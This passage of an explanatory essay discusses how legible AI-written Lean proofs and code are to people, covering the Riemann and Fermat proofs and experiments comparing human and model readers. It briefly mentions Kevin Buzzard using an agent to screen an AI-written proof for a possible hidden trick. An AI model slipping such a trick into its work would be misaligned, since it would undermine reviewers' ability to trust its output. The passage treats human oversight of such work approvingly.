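Jay reports that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while the new version takes one or two hours on an ordinary one.

Deleting unused code removed little of the original, so most of it must have been code that the theorem did depend on but that was far longer than necessary. The final argument made up only 6.6 percent of the original. The rest was code for the mathematical tools that the argument needs, many of which Mathlib lacked.

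People working with agents took over 17 million nearly uncommented lines and rebuilt them in five days. They had advantages that few successors have. They worked at the same company as Alpöge, and after any change they could check by computer, with certainty, whether the proof still held. But the case shows that agents with expert guidance can use work that people can barely read.

After the easy gains, further tidying did little to shrink the proof. Dehaye found that contributors merged more than 2,000 changes in the two days after the readable edition appeared, but the proof stayed at about 480,000 lines and the number of definitions and results that the theorem depends on fell by only 1.5 percent. He thinks the next big reduction will need a new mathematical idea rather than more tidying.

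### What mathematicians understood

Shortening the proof has not yet turned it into an explanation. Dehaye, who once worked on the Riemann zeta function, still doesn't find the new version elegant. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collected the first reactions to the original proof. The mathematician Terence Tao placed it at the far end of a range from proofs people can read to proofs that exist only in Lean. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected that distilling its ideas would take years.

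Mathematicians began that work at once, with help from AI. Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide the day after the release and a 265-page version a day later, both written with Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 hypotheses in classical terms, but it doesn't fully prove any of the 13. On December 2, Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gave a short derivation that also leaves out a key bound. After 12 days, people had a good outline of the argument, but a reader of either account still needed the Lean code to follow every step.

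De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that people should be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it. The Lean code falls short of that standard. Their argument is about what mathematicians want from a proof and does not cast doubt on the theorem. Engineers could similarly distinguish a program that works from one they can learn from, although many would settle for one that works.

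People also can't easily build on work they can't read. Claude produced a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician in the title, had an agent pick out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. He inspected the roughly 100 lines it found and was satisfied that a trick was extremely unlikely. But none of the code can enter Mathlib as it stands. The library doesn't accept reviews by AI, and its human reviewers, who already had about 3,000 open pull requests, are reluctant to read AI-generated code because most of what they receive is poor. As at He and colleagues' company, agents could write code faster than people could read it.

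### Where the two kinds of reader differ

Good names help models, as Le and colleagues' experiment showed, and surely help people too. The benefit of comments is less clear. In the recipe experiment, 79 percent of the solutions written with AI help added comments, compared with 54 percent of the others. Borg and colleagues say that AI tools tend to write comments that restate what the code does. They think such comments can help a model that edits the code later but offer people little, and can mislead them once the code changes. They did not test this. In the SonarSource experiment, extra comments mainly gave the agent more to read. Comments that explain why the code is written as it is probably matter most to both people and models, but a model may delete them when it tidies the code.

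People and models differ most in how much they can read. One participant in the recipe experiment used AI to add 10,788 lines to a program of about 2,500, and the result had the second-highest CodeHealth score of the first phase. About 90 percent of the new lines were comments, tests and a large styling library. Each file was fine on its own, but the next developer had to find their way around five times as much code. An agent can search a program like that in minutes, while a person has to choose what to skip and needs an overview to do that.

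A shorter program isn't necessarily more readable, though. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2026) trained a model to simplify Lean proofs, partly because overly long proofs are hard for people to understand. Yet the edition of the Riemann proof meant for people has four times as much code as the compact one, plus documentation and navigation guides. Lean accepts both. An agent would use fewer tokens to read the compact edition, but it might have to work out steps that the longer one spells out. Asking agents to make the same change in each edition would show which they handle better.

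So mostly the same qualities make a single function easy for people and models to work with, and the advice in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* may hold at that scale. But for a whole program, a good search tool and reliable tests could meet an agent's needs and still leave an engineer with no practical way to start understanding the code.

### What AI companies ask of their models

In its constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants the model to behave, Anthropic asks Claude to keep its work and notes legible to humans. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI prioritized legibility to Codex. The two aims overlap on names, tests and recorded reasons but could conflict over length. Claude also works under other people's instructions. Alpöge said he had deliberately aimed for length, and the readable edition appeared only after Sernau and his colleagues set out to make one.

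The main experiments on agents' notes can't show whether Claude or any other model meets this standard. KC and Budathoki gave the notes to other models rather than to people, and SlopCodeBench measures the structure of code without having people read it. Borg and colleagues' design would be a good way to test this. Researchers could give engineers the same agent-built program with or without the agent's notes, time them making a change, check whether the change broke anything, and ask them to explain why the program works as it does. Tests with only models can measure how long a change takes and whether it breaks anything, but not whether a person understands the program well enough to take responsibility for it.
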